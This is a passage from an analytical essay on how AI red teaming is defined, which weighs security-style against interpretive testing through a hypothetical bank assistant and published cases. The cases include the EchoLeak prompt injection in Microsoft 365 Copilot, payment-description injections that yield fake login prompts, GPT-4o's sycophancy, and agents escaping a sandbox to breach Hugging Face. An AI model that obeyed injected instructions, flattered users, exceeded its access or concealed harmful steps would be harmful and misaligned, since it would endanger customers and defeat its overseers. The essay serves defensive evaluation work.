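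The researchers also stress that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but in their own breakdown it was slightly higher on replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The differences between subjects were modest. On the five-point scale, scores differed from the raters' average by about 0.6 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the subject with the least disagreement. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

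Explicit criteria can improve agreement between raters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among human raters who applied criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, to replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. But the paper leaves rating by domain experts to future work, so the result may show only that non-experts can apply the criteria consistently, and specialists might still reject some of the verdicts.

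### OpenAI's evaluation of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, reports a large interpretive evaluation with expert judges. OpenAI wrote guides to desired and undesired behaviour in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared a new version of GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also used automated judges to compare the new version with the GPT-5 of August 2025:

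| Subject | Clinicians' sample | Reduction in undesired replies from GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' figures are reductions relative to GPT-4o, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 39 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 40 per cent to about 24, or from 4 per cent to about 2.4. The clinicians' results also can't be used to confirm the size of the improvement measured by the automated evaluation, because the two evaluations had different judges and compared GPT-5 with different models.

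The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported the same result as the experts disagreeing as much as 29 per cent of the time. OpenAI gives no figure corrected for chance, such as kappa, and doesn't say what share of replies the clinicians marked as undesired, which readers would need to calculate one. If two clinicians agreed on 74 per cent of replies, kappa would be 0.48 if each had marked half the replies as undesired, but only 0.19 if each had marked a fifth.

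The reductions still suggest a real improvement, because disagreement between careful raters is more likely to blur a difference between models than to create one. But this holds only if the raters had no reason to favour the newer model. Jafari and colleagues hid the source of each reply from their psychiatrists, whereas OpenAI's post doesn't mention blinding.

According to OpenAI's addendum, the company built the new automated tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. The August model's low scores therefore partly reflect how OpenAI chose the questions. Because replies vary, even the same model might have done somewhat better on a second attempt. Selection alone probably can't explain a rise from 27 to 92 per cent, but the size of the rise is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, and OpenAI warns that the error rates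 don't represent average use.

OpenAI estimated that, in ordinary use, replies that fell short of its guides became 65 per cent less common in conversations about mental health and self-harm, and about 80 per cent less common in those about emotional reliance. These estimates depend on finding very rare conversations. About 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania. A detector that caught every such message and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says its estimates may change materially.

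OpenAI has since added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety review before release, according to its *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*, which covers GPT-5.1. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations but gave no results. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses within a single long conversation improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others.

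The May post again omits the starting rates, and it gives no new figure for agreement between clinicians. It reports that the notes ChatGPT now keeps about earlier signs of danger scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, without explaining who or what scored them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* adds tests based on safety standards for teenagers. OpenAI runs all its safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way.

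### The second Generative Red Team

AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the DEF CON conference, asked participants in its 2024 challenge, Generative Red Team 2, for findings that were also evaluations. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that the 2023 event had rewarded single examples of a model behaving badly and that this time the group wanted "real model evaluations". The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to McGregor and colleagues, several of whom helped judge the entries, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

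A panel of staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-research organisation, acted as the company receiving the reports. They asked whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The panel sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because they showed a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. A single failure didn't contradict OLMo's documentation, because a system with random outputs could not be guaranteed in its documentation never to fail. In conventional software, one working example might be enough to establish a vulnerability.

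After half a day of judging, the organisers had to change the rewards. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced $500 for evidence that required a change to the model card and $50 for a single prompt that produced a violation. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller payment, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreak prompts. Both the original standard and the new restriction frustrated one security engineer, who had begun with single jailbreaks. After several talks with the panel, he produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

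The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, which made it harder for participants to show the judges only the failures. Spot checks exposed several reports whose claims didn't match their data. But participants couldn't label each reply in the software, for example as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in ordinary text. McGregor and colleagues consider such labelling the most valuable improvement organisers could make. With labels, a judge could see how many replies had failed and which ones the participant had counted.

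The panel also found that some reports reflected how the organisers had connected the model to its safety filter. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. Participants didn't know about this setup, which made jailbreaks easier. A failure rate from the event therefore applies to that setup, and connecting the same model and filter differently could change it.

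Documentation gave the judges a common standard, but they still had to make difficult choices. Whether a reply was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the laws and customs of the user's country. The standard could also be incomplete. The prize-winning report on legal advice succeeded partly because the model card seemed to permit that use. Other documentation from the Allen Institute already ruled it out, but the participants hadn't seen it.

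McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could list the uses they support and treat everything else as unsupported, rather than claim general usefulness and add exceptions after something goes wrong. With a list, testers would know more clearly what to check, but a developer could also avoid findings by promising very little. If the bank's only statement in its documentation was that its chatbot "may make mistakes", a tester could collect hundreds of bad answers about missed payments without contradicting it. The organisers had made OLMo's claims deliberately ambitious to give participants plenty to disprove.

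## What each definition leaves untested

Even a carefully measured failure rate covers only the failures testers looked for, and their definition of red teaming largely determines what they look for. Asking who initiates a harm and where its effects occur helps to locate the gaps.

Suppose the bank replaces its chatbot with an assistant that reads the documents customers upload and can move money between their accounts without waiting for their approval. It can't pay anyone else. Similar products are close to release. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant*, the UK bank Starling plans, by the end of 2026, to let all its retail customers set up payments by speaking to an assistant. The assistant prepares the payment, and the customer authorises it with a tap. Starling expects to offer small businesses a version that can pay an invoice from an uploaded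 picture.

### Six kinds of harm

The two questions produce a grid of six cells. A definition covers a cell by design if a competent team following it would look there without further instructions. It covers a cell by extension if the team would look there only when someone widened the plan, or would find a fault there only while looking for something else.

| Who sets the harm going | Harm to the organisation's data and systems | Harm to people |
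|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker | Security-style by design; interpretive by extension | Both by extension |
| An ordinary user | Both by extension | Interpretive by design; outside the security-style definition |
| The AI system itself | Neither reliably | Neither reliably |

Security-style red teaming usually simulates an attacker, such as one who gets the bank's assistant to disclose other customers' records. Interpretive evaluators sometimes test for such leaks too, as when volunteers at DEF CON in 2023 tried to extract a planted credit card number. But they mostly work by prompting, and CSET pointed out after the event that hackers can also steal the model, take data through a connected plugin, or poison the training data. A definition built around prompts also leaves out AI systems that don't take instructions in words, so the bank's fraud-detection model, for example, might never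 appear in the test plan.

The same attacker might use the assistant against a customer, perhaps to trick her into giving up her password. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha and colleagues observe that traditional cyber red teams focus mainly on harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, so the bank has to name its customers as possible victims in the threat model. Interpretive evaluators can play abusive users and judge what the assistant writes, but they usually assess only the text. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that exercises end once harmful content appears, without examining whether or how someone could use it.

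Honest customers can also cause trouble for the bank. One might upload a folder of her whole family's medical letters, which the bank has no reason to hold. Another might ask about a late fee and be promised a waiver that no member of staff would have offered. Security testers posing as thieves may discover the underlying weakness, and evaluators may notice the promise but could easily pass it as a kind reply.

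Interpretive evaluation is meant to find cases in which an honest customer is harmed by the answer she gets. Security testers have no attacker to imitate in such cases. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming's adversarial origins established a view of harm as something hostile people impose, which draws attention away from the everyday vulnerabilities of different users. Assuming that users are well-intentioned also causes problems. *Organization Matters* criticizes discussions of responsible AI for often making this assumption and neglecting malicious users. Microsoft's red team considers both kinds of user.

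In the bottom row, the assistant takes a harmful step that nobody requested. For example, a customer asks it to make sure her rent gets paid, and it empties a savings account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. In another case, a transfer fails and the assistant completes it with a function reserved for bank staff. Sinha and colleagues note that such cases differ from the usual threat models because the software is the adversary, though they see a parallel with insider threats, where an employee misuses access the employer granted. A security team could adopt that parallel, but it would have to guess what the assistant might do. Evaluators who read only the replies could miss the harmful step, because the assistant might report that the rent was paid and leave out the penalty.

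A harm belongs in the row of the person whose act started it. If a customer innocently uploads a fraudster's doctored invoice, the harm goes in the attacker's row. A bad answer to a sincere question goes in the user's row, even though the user did nothing wrong. The columns also overlap, since leaked account records harm both the bank and the people they describe. Because the grid is for checking a test plan for omissions, a harm that fits two cells needs to appear in only one.

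### An attacker's email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs privately reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker wants a company's confidential information. He has no account there and can't put questions to Copilot, but he can email an employee who occasionally uses it for ordinary tasks, such as summarising recent messages.

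When the employee asked a question that led Copilot to read the email, the attacker's hidden instructions could make it send out information from her files, even if she hadn't opened an attachment or clicked a link. The attack also got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a program designed to recognise prompt injection.

Microsoft deployed a complete fix in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of ten. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection worked as a way to take data from an AI product in commercial use. They also report no evidence that criminals exploited it. The case therefore shows that outsiders could have stolen data this way, but there are no known victims from whom to estimate the damage.

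Interpretive evaluation would probably not have found the flaw, although this is an inference. The data left through the software that displayed Copilot's answer, so the employee would have seen at most something like a broken image. An evaluator judging the reply for accuracy and tone might have passed it. More importantly, the organisers would have had no reason to put a hostile email in the inbox before asking the question unless they were already working from a threat model.

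The security definition provides a reason to send the email, but the case doesn't show that companies which adopt the definition catch these flaws in time. More than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their work by mid-2024, and outside researchers found the problem months later.

A demonstration at a European bank involved an attack that could harm customers. Blue41, a security company, tested the bank's assistant by transferring a cent or two to a customer's account and writing instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could present a fraudulent request to log in again as if it came from the bank. The bank had guardrails, but the text looked like ordinary transaction data when read by itself. Blue41 says that the bank made changes and that both organisations confirmed they worked. Outsiders can't verify the details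 because Blue41, which sells monitoring for such assistants, doesn't name the bank.

In this case, an interpretive evaluator would have recognised the fault immediately if it had appeared on screen, because no reasonable standard would allow the assistant to deceive a customer about her login. But an evaluator who asked the same question about a clean test account would have received a good answer. I infer that the evaluators' test material would have been inadequate, even though their judgement would have been sound.

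### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a slight change in how the model gave advice could affect many conversations.

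OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on some high-stakes subjects, including suicide and health, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Results from its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, as did those from an A/B test, which compared the reactions and usage of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users.

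Before each release, OpenAI's own experts spend time talking to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

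Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), pointed out that OpenAI's own Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test that applied that section to a set of replies and counted the failures before release.

User approval was a poor substitute for that test because it had probably helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so people who enjoy agreement would reward it both in training and in the test. The bank could make the same mistake by asking customers in debt whether they liked the assistant's answers, since "Don't worry about the missed payment" might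 score well.

Security-style testing almost certainly wouldn't have found the fault, though this is also an inference. Every attempt to steal data or take over an account could have failed while the model still praised users' bad ideas. Even a jailbreak specialist looks for output the model is supposed to withhold, which doesn't usually include agreement.

The case is weaker evidence that a formal interpretive evaluation would have prevented the release. The experts' unease suggests that people who judged the replies could detect something wrong, but OpenAI is describing it in hindsight. It doesn't say how many earlier updates also felt slightly off but caused no trouble. If there were many, overruling the experts was more reasonable than it now looks. A count of sycophantic replies would have given managers something more definite to weigh against the favourable A/B test, but they could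 still have ignored it.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to let users volunteer to try some releases early and give feedback. These changes give interpretive findings more influence, but they would have little bearing on a flaw like the one in Copilot.

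### OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

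OpenAI had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks inside a test, but nobody directed them to attack Hugging Face. The breach therefore belongs in the bottom row. It mainly harmed organisations' data and systems.

Neither definition gives good reason to believe that testers would have found the fault in advance. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the models worked, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. A red team that treated the agents as hostile insiders might have found some of them, but this is a generous inference, because the team would have had to anticipate what hundreds of agents would try over days of work. Interpretive evaluators could have recognised from a record of the agents' actions that an attack on another company was unacceptable, but by then the attack would already have happened. Ordinary conversations with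 one model at a time would probably not have led to such an attack.

The models' setup would have complicated any test. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. Testing the finished product, as people who want realistic tests often recommend, might therefore have made the behaviour look very rare, even though the less restricted version inside the company did the damage. The bank should ask which versions of its assistant its engineers run internally, and with what access.

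OpenAI thinks monitoring would have worked better. It already had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from running them on events the company already understood, so it probably overstates how well they would have worked. Someone also has to act on a warning. One internal team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but these signs didn't get the response OpenAI now thinks they deserved.

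Until recently, security specialists had some reason to give this row little attention. In September 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* said that misaligned systems, meaning those that act against their developers' intentions, appeared to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, though the concern might grow as agents became more capable. The July breach began in an artificial scenario and reached a real company. It may not be an isolated case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants firms to log such incidents and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. This would help testers learn what to look for, but only after something had gone wrong.

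### Spending 40 tester-days on the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank has 40 tester-days to spend on its new assistant before launch. A manager who understands red teaming as simulated attack might approve the following plan. The day counts are illustrative.

| Security-style plan | Days |
|---|---|
| Agree the rules of engagement and choose attackers to imitate | 4 |
| Map the documents, databases, permissions and payment functions that the assistant can reach | 5 |
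| Hide instructions in uploaded documents and payment descriptions | 10 |
| Try to reach other customers' records and accounts | 7 |
| Look for conventional software flaws in the app and its connections | 5 |
| Try to deceive help-desk staff | 3 |
| Combine weaknesses to reach the attacker's goal, and see whether the bank notices | 3 |
| Report the findings and attack the repairs | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

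The assistant can't send money to a stranger, so a thief needs more than one step. He might use a doctored invoice to get the assistant to move a customer's savings into her current account, then phone her and talk her into paying him. A red team could also usefully profile an estranged husband who still shares a joint account and wants to empty it before his wife finds out. He doesn't need to steal a password, and a team thinking only of outside hackers might overlook him.

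Under this plan, the team could write an excellent report on the assistant's defences without ever asking it about a missed mortgage payment. They wouldn't learn whether the assistant misreads a letter about arrears or reassures people who ought to seek help. They might also miss an honest mistake with money. If a customer says "put everything in savings", the assistant may obey and leave nothing in the current account for that night's electricity bill.

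A manager who understands red teaming as interpretive evaluation might spend the same 40 days like this:

| Interpretive plan | Days |
|---|---|
| Choose the harms to look for and write the standard with debt advisers | 5 |
| Recruit and brief testers, including people who have missed payments | 4 |
| Talk sincerely to the assistant about debt, redundancy and bereavement | 10 |
| Ask it to explain letters, statements and bills | 6 |
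| Ask it to move money in vague, mistaken or panicky terms | 5 |
| Provoke it and try to trick it | 2 |
| Rate the conversations and settle disagreements | 6 |
| Report the findings and repeat failed conversations after changes | 2 |
| Total | 40 |

These testers would probably find the misread letter, the false reassurance and the unpaid electricity bill. But they would upload genuine letters and bills, so they could spend six days on documents without testing a hidden instruction. In their two days of trickery, they would be more likely to elicit offensive or forbidden text than to find a way into somebody else's account. Nobody would ring the help desk or check whether the bank's security staff noticed an intrusion.

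*Organization Matters* says that red teams often lack a direct connection with users, and recruiting people who have missed payments supplies one. But the recruits know they are in a test, and their homes aren't at risk if the assistant gets the answer wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites researchers who drew on the 2023 DEF CON event to argue that red teaming can't effectively assess the harms that arise once people use AI in society.

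Both plans also finish before launch. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests combining red teaming with field testing, which observes a system in use. The aim is to learn whether the weaknesses testers provoked also appear in ordinary use and whether repeated questions create new ones. The bank could run a field test with a few hundred volunteers, but it would first need to decide what the assistant must never do with their money.

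### What a 20/20 split gives up

A compromise that gave each team 20 days would halve its budget but cut its testing time by more than half, because preparation and reporting don't shrink in proportion to the budget. In the security-style plan, the rules, the map, the report and the retest take 12 of the 40 days, leaving 28 for attacks. If that work still took 12 days, a 20-day exercise would leave only eight. Preparation and reporting take 11 days of the interpretive plan, so if they also stayed the same, the time for conversations and rating would fall from 29 days to nine. Each team would lose about 70 per cent of its testing time, though they could recover a few days by sharing dummy accounts and the map of the system.

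With eight days, the security team would probably concentrate on hidden instructions and other customers' accounts. It might drop the help desk, the search for conventional software flaws and the attempt to combine weaknesses. That would be a serious loss, because without trying to combine weaknesses, CAISI might have reported the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent as minor.

The evaluators would lose precision. If each day of conversation and rating produced ten finished cases, they would collect 290 in 29 days, and if none failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 per cent. Nine days would produce 90 cases and a limit of about 3.3 per cent. If they split the 90 equally between debt, redundancy and bereavement, the limit for each subject would be about 10 per cent. The short exercise could still expose a common failure, but finding no failures would be much less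 reassuring.

If the bank has done neither kind of testing, splitting the 40 days equally is still better than giving them all to one team. Each team will probably find the easiest faults early, and knowing nothing about one area is more dangerous than searching both shallowly. The bank has no reason to keep the split equal afterwards. Blue41 warns that injected instructions become riskier once an assistant can use tools or operate accounts, so the bank should move days to the security team if it later lets its assistant pay strangers. The evaluators would need more days if the bank removed the assistant's power to make transfers and promoted it as a source of debt advice.

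The 20/20 plan still sets aside nothing for harm the assistant starts by itself. Testers could look for it by giving the assistant long or impossible tasks on dummy accounts, leaving it running, and comparing every action in the log with what the customer had asked for. Even five days of this would take up more than half of one team's testing time. The bank could reduce the need for this testing by limiting the size of transfers and requiring a final tap from the customer, as Starling does. The customer would then have a chance to stop the assistant from emptying her savings to pay the rent, provided the screen mentioned the penalty and she read it before tapping.

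## The arguments over which activity deserves the name

The bank's customers need protection from both thieves and bad advice, whatever the bank calls the testing. The name still matters because a company that has promised to red-team a product will probably give the budget and the final say to the people it considers red-teamers. Arguments over the word therefore get mixed up with arguments over budgets and expertise, and a good argument about one may have no bearing on the others.

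### The security case

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* sets out the security case in detail. It concludes that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, so organisations should combine the two groups' skills and methods. The argument runs roughly like this:

- A red team's defining feature is that it emulates an adversary.
- Most AI products consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software.
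- Attackers take the easiest way in and don't care whether it runs through the model or the software.
- A team that tests only the model, or only the software, therefore fails to emulate an adversary.
- Cyber red teams already have the threat models, rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and tools that AI red teams mostly lack.
- Extending these to AI would be faster, easier and cheaper than starting again.

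The claim about attackers is hard to dispute. In the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the instructions went in through an email and the data came out through the software that displayed the answer, so a test of the model alone would have missed both. By the same reasoning, security teams that ignore the model would miss part of an attack. Sinha and colleagues accept this and want each group to learn from the other.

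Only the definition of a red team is directly relevant to which activity deserves the name. The paper takes it from a glossary by the Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body concerned with the security of sensitive government computers. The glossary is good evidence of what security specialists mean by the term, but it can't show that everyone else must mean the same. Accepting its definition already excludes a tester who plays an honest customer. Readers who reject it still have good reasons to test whole systems, but no reason to deny that tester the name.

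The argument about methods is mostly practical. Sinha and colleagues point out that cyber red teaming expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices, and they expect it to cover AI too. But interpretive evaluators can adopt much of security practice without becoming security testers, because rules of engagement and disclosure procedures don't require an attacker. The bank and a group of debt advisers could agree in writing on what the advisers may test, whom they must tell and when they may publish. For the 2024 DEF CON event, McGregor and colleagues borrowed from the culture of vulnerability reporting and applied it to a broader range of failures. They found that it fit imperfectly, partly because "vulnerability" isn't always a useful concept for a system whose outputs vary.

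### What the hackers object to

*The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* is more blunt, with a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the hacker conference and the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, published the almanack in early 2025. The introduction says that hackers delight in shocking language but expect facts to back it up.

The chapter's main complaint is that "a collection of great hacks" hasn't made AI systems secure, though its title could be read as a verdict on people who try to make chatbots say rude things. It argues that companies should move beyond "penetrate and patch", the cycle of breaking a product and repairing the break, and design security in from the start. This criticism applies to security-style red teaming at least as much as to interpretive evaluation. The chapter also treats harm to users as part of its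 subject, listing bias and hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) alongside prompt injection among the faults that engineers should prevent.

Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village and ran both Generative Red Team events, wrote the chapter's central argument. He blames poor documentation, because testers have nothing against which to judge a model's behaviour if its developer hasn't properly described what the model is for. He also thinks any small team writing evaluations on its own, whether at Microsoft, a university or a government agency, will miss some uses of a general-purpose model.

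Cattell wants developers to start with the uses they intend and the restrictions they want, then consider possible harms. Outsiders could report faults, including faults in the evaluations, through a disclosure programme. He compares this with the regulation of critical medical devices, under which, he says, manufacturers must make vague "best efforts" before release but meet detailed disclosure requirements afterwards. Red teaming could be one of those efforts. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* describes the proposal as a shared system for tracking AI flaws, like the one for ordinary software vulnerabilities.

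The chapter draws mainly on Cattell's experience of running the events. It doesn't compare products that were red teamed with products that weren't, so it can't show how much the practice helps or harms. In a press release for the next year's edition, the University of Chicago Harris Cyber Policy Initiative (2026) calls global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative", also without comparative evidence. Majumdar and colleagues report a similar worry among researchers and connect it to the lack of agreement on scope and on how to assess results.

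### Whether red teaming needs an adversary

A few months earlier, Cattell had made a narrower argument about the word in the abstract of his BSides Las Vegas keynote, *"Secure AI" is 20 years old* (2024). He complains of a new wave of "AI red teamers" who don't know the field's history or purpose. Some protect a company's brand by making it harder for a model to say bad things, and others assess safety, for example by testing for bias. In Cattell's view neither group is really red teaming, because "there isn't an adversary". He includes himself among those who have abused the term and calls his 2023 event the "misnamed Generative Red Team", though Generative Red Team 2 kept the name when it opened three days after the talk.

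At the bank, one tester might protect the brand by making the chatbot swear, so that engineers can prevent an embarrassing screenshot. Another might ask the same loan question under an English name and a Nigerian name, then compare the answers for bias. A third might pose as a fraudster, and Cattell would reserve the term "red teaming" for this tester's work.

Slides published by AI Village make a different distinction. They use "adversarial testing" for individual attacks that try to make a model break a safety policy, such as prompts for toxic or biased output. They use "red teaming" for simulating an attack from end to end, starting from a scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Their example is a crime group that coordinates attacks to get past an automated system for preventing abuse. Sending the bank's chatbot 50 jailbreaks would be adversarial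 testing under these definitions, but not red teaming.

Cattell uses another criterion in the 2025 chapter. He writes that red teaming looks for unknown problems, whereas evaluations and ordinary software tests look for known ones. This distinction doesn't depend on an adversary. A debt adviser who talks to the chatbot for a day to see what goes wrong is looking for unknown problems, and so would be a red-teamer by the chapter's standard but not by the keynote's. A security engineer who replays last year's attacks is looking for known problems, and would be a red-teamer only by the keynote's standard, provided the engineer was playing an attacker.

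These differences weaken the claim that security specialists had one settled meaning that newcomers corrupted. They don't make the security definition useless, since most words have unclear cases.

### The interpretive case

Gillespie and colleagues never quite argue that interpretive evaluation deserves the name. They define red-teaming as probing a system "as an adversary would", and say that feedback from users isn't strictly red-teaming because it needn't be adversarial. Their essay asks social scientists and computer scientists to study the work together, including the values behind it and its effects on the people who do it. It nevertheless contains most of an argument for the broader meaning:

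- Nobody can test for harmful output without deciding what counts as harmful.
- That decision is a value judgement, which technical facts about the model can't settle.
- Someone makes the judgement whether or not anyone acknowledges it.
- Many harmful answers reach people who had no hostile intention.
- A red team exists to find failures that a product's makers have overlooked.

If all these claims are true, people who look for bad answers given to ordinary users, and openly judge those answers, are doing red teaming. The conclusion depends on the claim about a red team's purpose, which the essay doesn't state. It comes closest when it describes AI red-teamers as "a kind of adversary to the intended or presumed use" of a product.

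Its best evidence about unacknowledged judgements comes from the early history of social media. Platforms first relied on their engineers and other employees to decide which posts were harmful. An early approach to moderation amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". Some harms seemed obvious to these employees, but they often underestimated the harms faced by women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Staff had to judge each post, and users with different experiences could suffer from what the staff missed.

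Gillespie and colleagues see the same pattern in AI companies, which seldom explain their standards or discuss whether their own teams are the right people to set them. The comparison with platforms is imperfect because a platform decides whether to remove what a user wrote, while an AI company decides what its own product should write. The AI company therefore probably has less excuse for leaving its standards unstated.

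Test data can contain such judgements too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe a red-teaming dataset that defines harm by people's preferences about which outputs are harmful. Anyone who reuses it also adopts those people's views. The instructions for an exercise have a similar effect, which is why Feffer and colleagues call the exercise's coverage of risks "a design decision rather than a discovery".

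The essay also gives an example of harm without an attacker. A person with a history of eating disorders asks for dieting advice, and the model gives an answer that could harm her. The tester has to imagine her circumstances as carefully as a security tester imagines an attacker's.

The essay presents no new study. It draws on its authors' earlier research on content moderation and similar work. All four are at Microsoft Research, though they say they used no internal company information. The essay's claims about value judgements are still convincing, and they show that someone should do this work and explain the standard behind it. Those claims would remain true if everyone called the work "auditing", but the case for calling it "red teaming" depends on what red teams are for.

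### Whether AI differs in kind from software

Sinha and colleagues respond to an alternative view that AI systems and software differ in kind, so testers should concentrate on the problems specific to each. Some of its supporters want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and others want separate bug bounties with different rules. Supporters fear that treating AI red teaming as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

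Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers make no such distinction. They add that engineers can sometimes use the right controls to build a secure system from insecure parts, so someone has to examine the whole system.

This is a good answer for theft. If a hidden instruction makes the bank's assistant disclose account records, the bank has lost its records, though by an unusual route, and splitting the investigation between two teams would make little sense. But the paper also recognises that AI failures are harder to predict and explain than most software faults. This affects how testers find and prove them, so AI and software vulnerabilities are less alike than the answer suggests.

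Using the word "vulnerability" also assumes part of the conclusion. If it means a weakness that an adversary can exploit, all vulnerabilities have that much in common by definition, and the word excludes failures without an adversary, such as the lawyers' made-up citations. The reply is therefore a reason to test attacks on AI and attacks on software together, but not to include the lawyers' problem in the same programme.

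### Whether judgements of harm are too vague to act on

A security engineer might agree that cold or misleading answers matter but object that nobody can act on findings so open to dispute. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) lends this objection some support by describing decisions about what counts as a failure or a harm as often "deeply subjective" and uncertain. People who use programs to automate prompting still have to make those decisions themselves.

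The reply is that security findings also depend on judgements, although they may be hard to see in a numerical score. Severity scores, such as the one for the Copilot flaw, usually come from a published formula, but an analyst supplies the inputs and may have to make judgements such as whether losing certain information would be serious.

Suppose the bank finds two flaws. One exposes the names and addresses of 10,000 customers, and the other reveals which 40 customers asked for help with gambling debts. The engineers can measure how easy each flaw is to exploit, but they can't determine from those measurements which exposure is worse. A bank that took Sinha and colleagues' advice on valuing assets too literally might assign a low priority to a leak that humiliates 40 people but costs the bank almost nothing.

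The reply shows that security work also involves value judgements, but not that the two kinds of judgement are equally reliable. Most people agree that a stranger shouldn't see a customer's balance, whereas three psychiatrists who scored the same AI responses agreed poorly. A fair comparison would also need to measure how often security analysts agree when rating the same flaws. Until someone makes that comparison, the objection is best treated as a demand for clearer standards. It can justify sending back a report that only calls a response "unsupportive", but not one showing that the chatbot failed in 30 of 200 conversations to tell customers where to get free debt advice.

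### Whether evaluation should just be called evaluation

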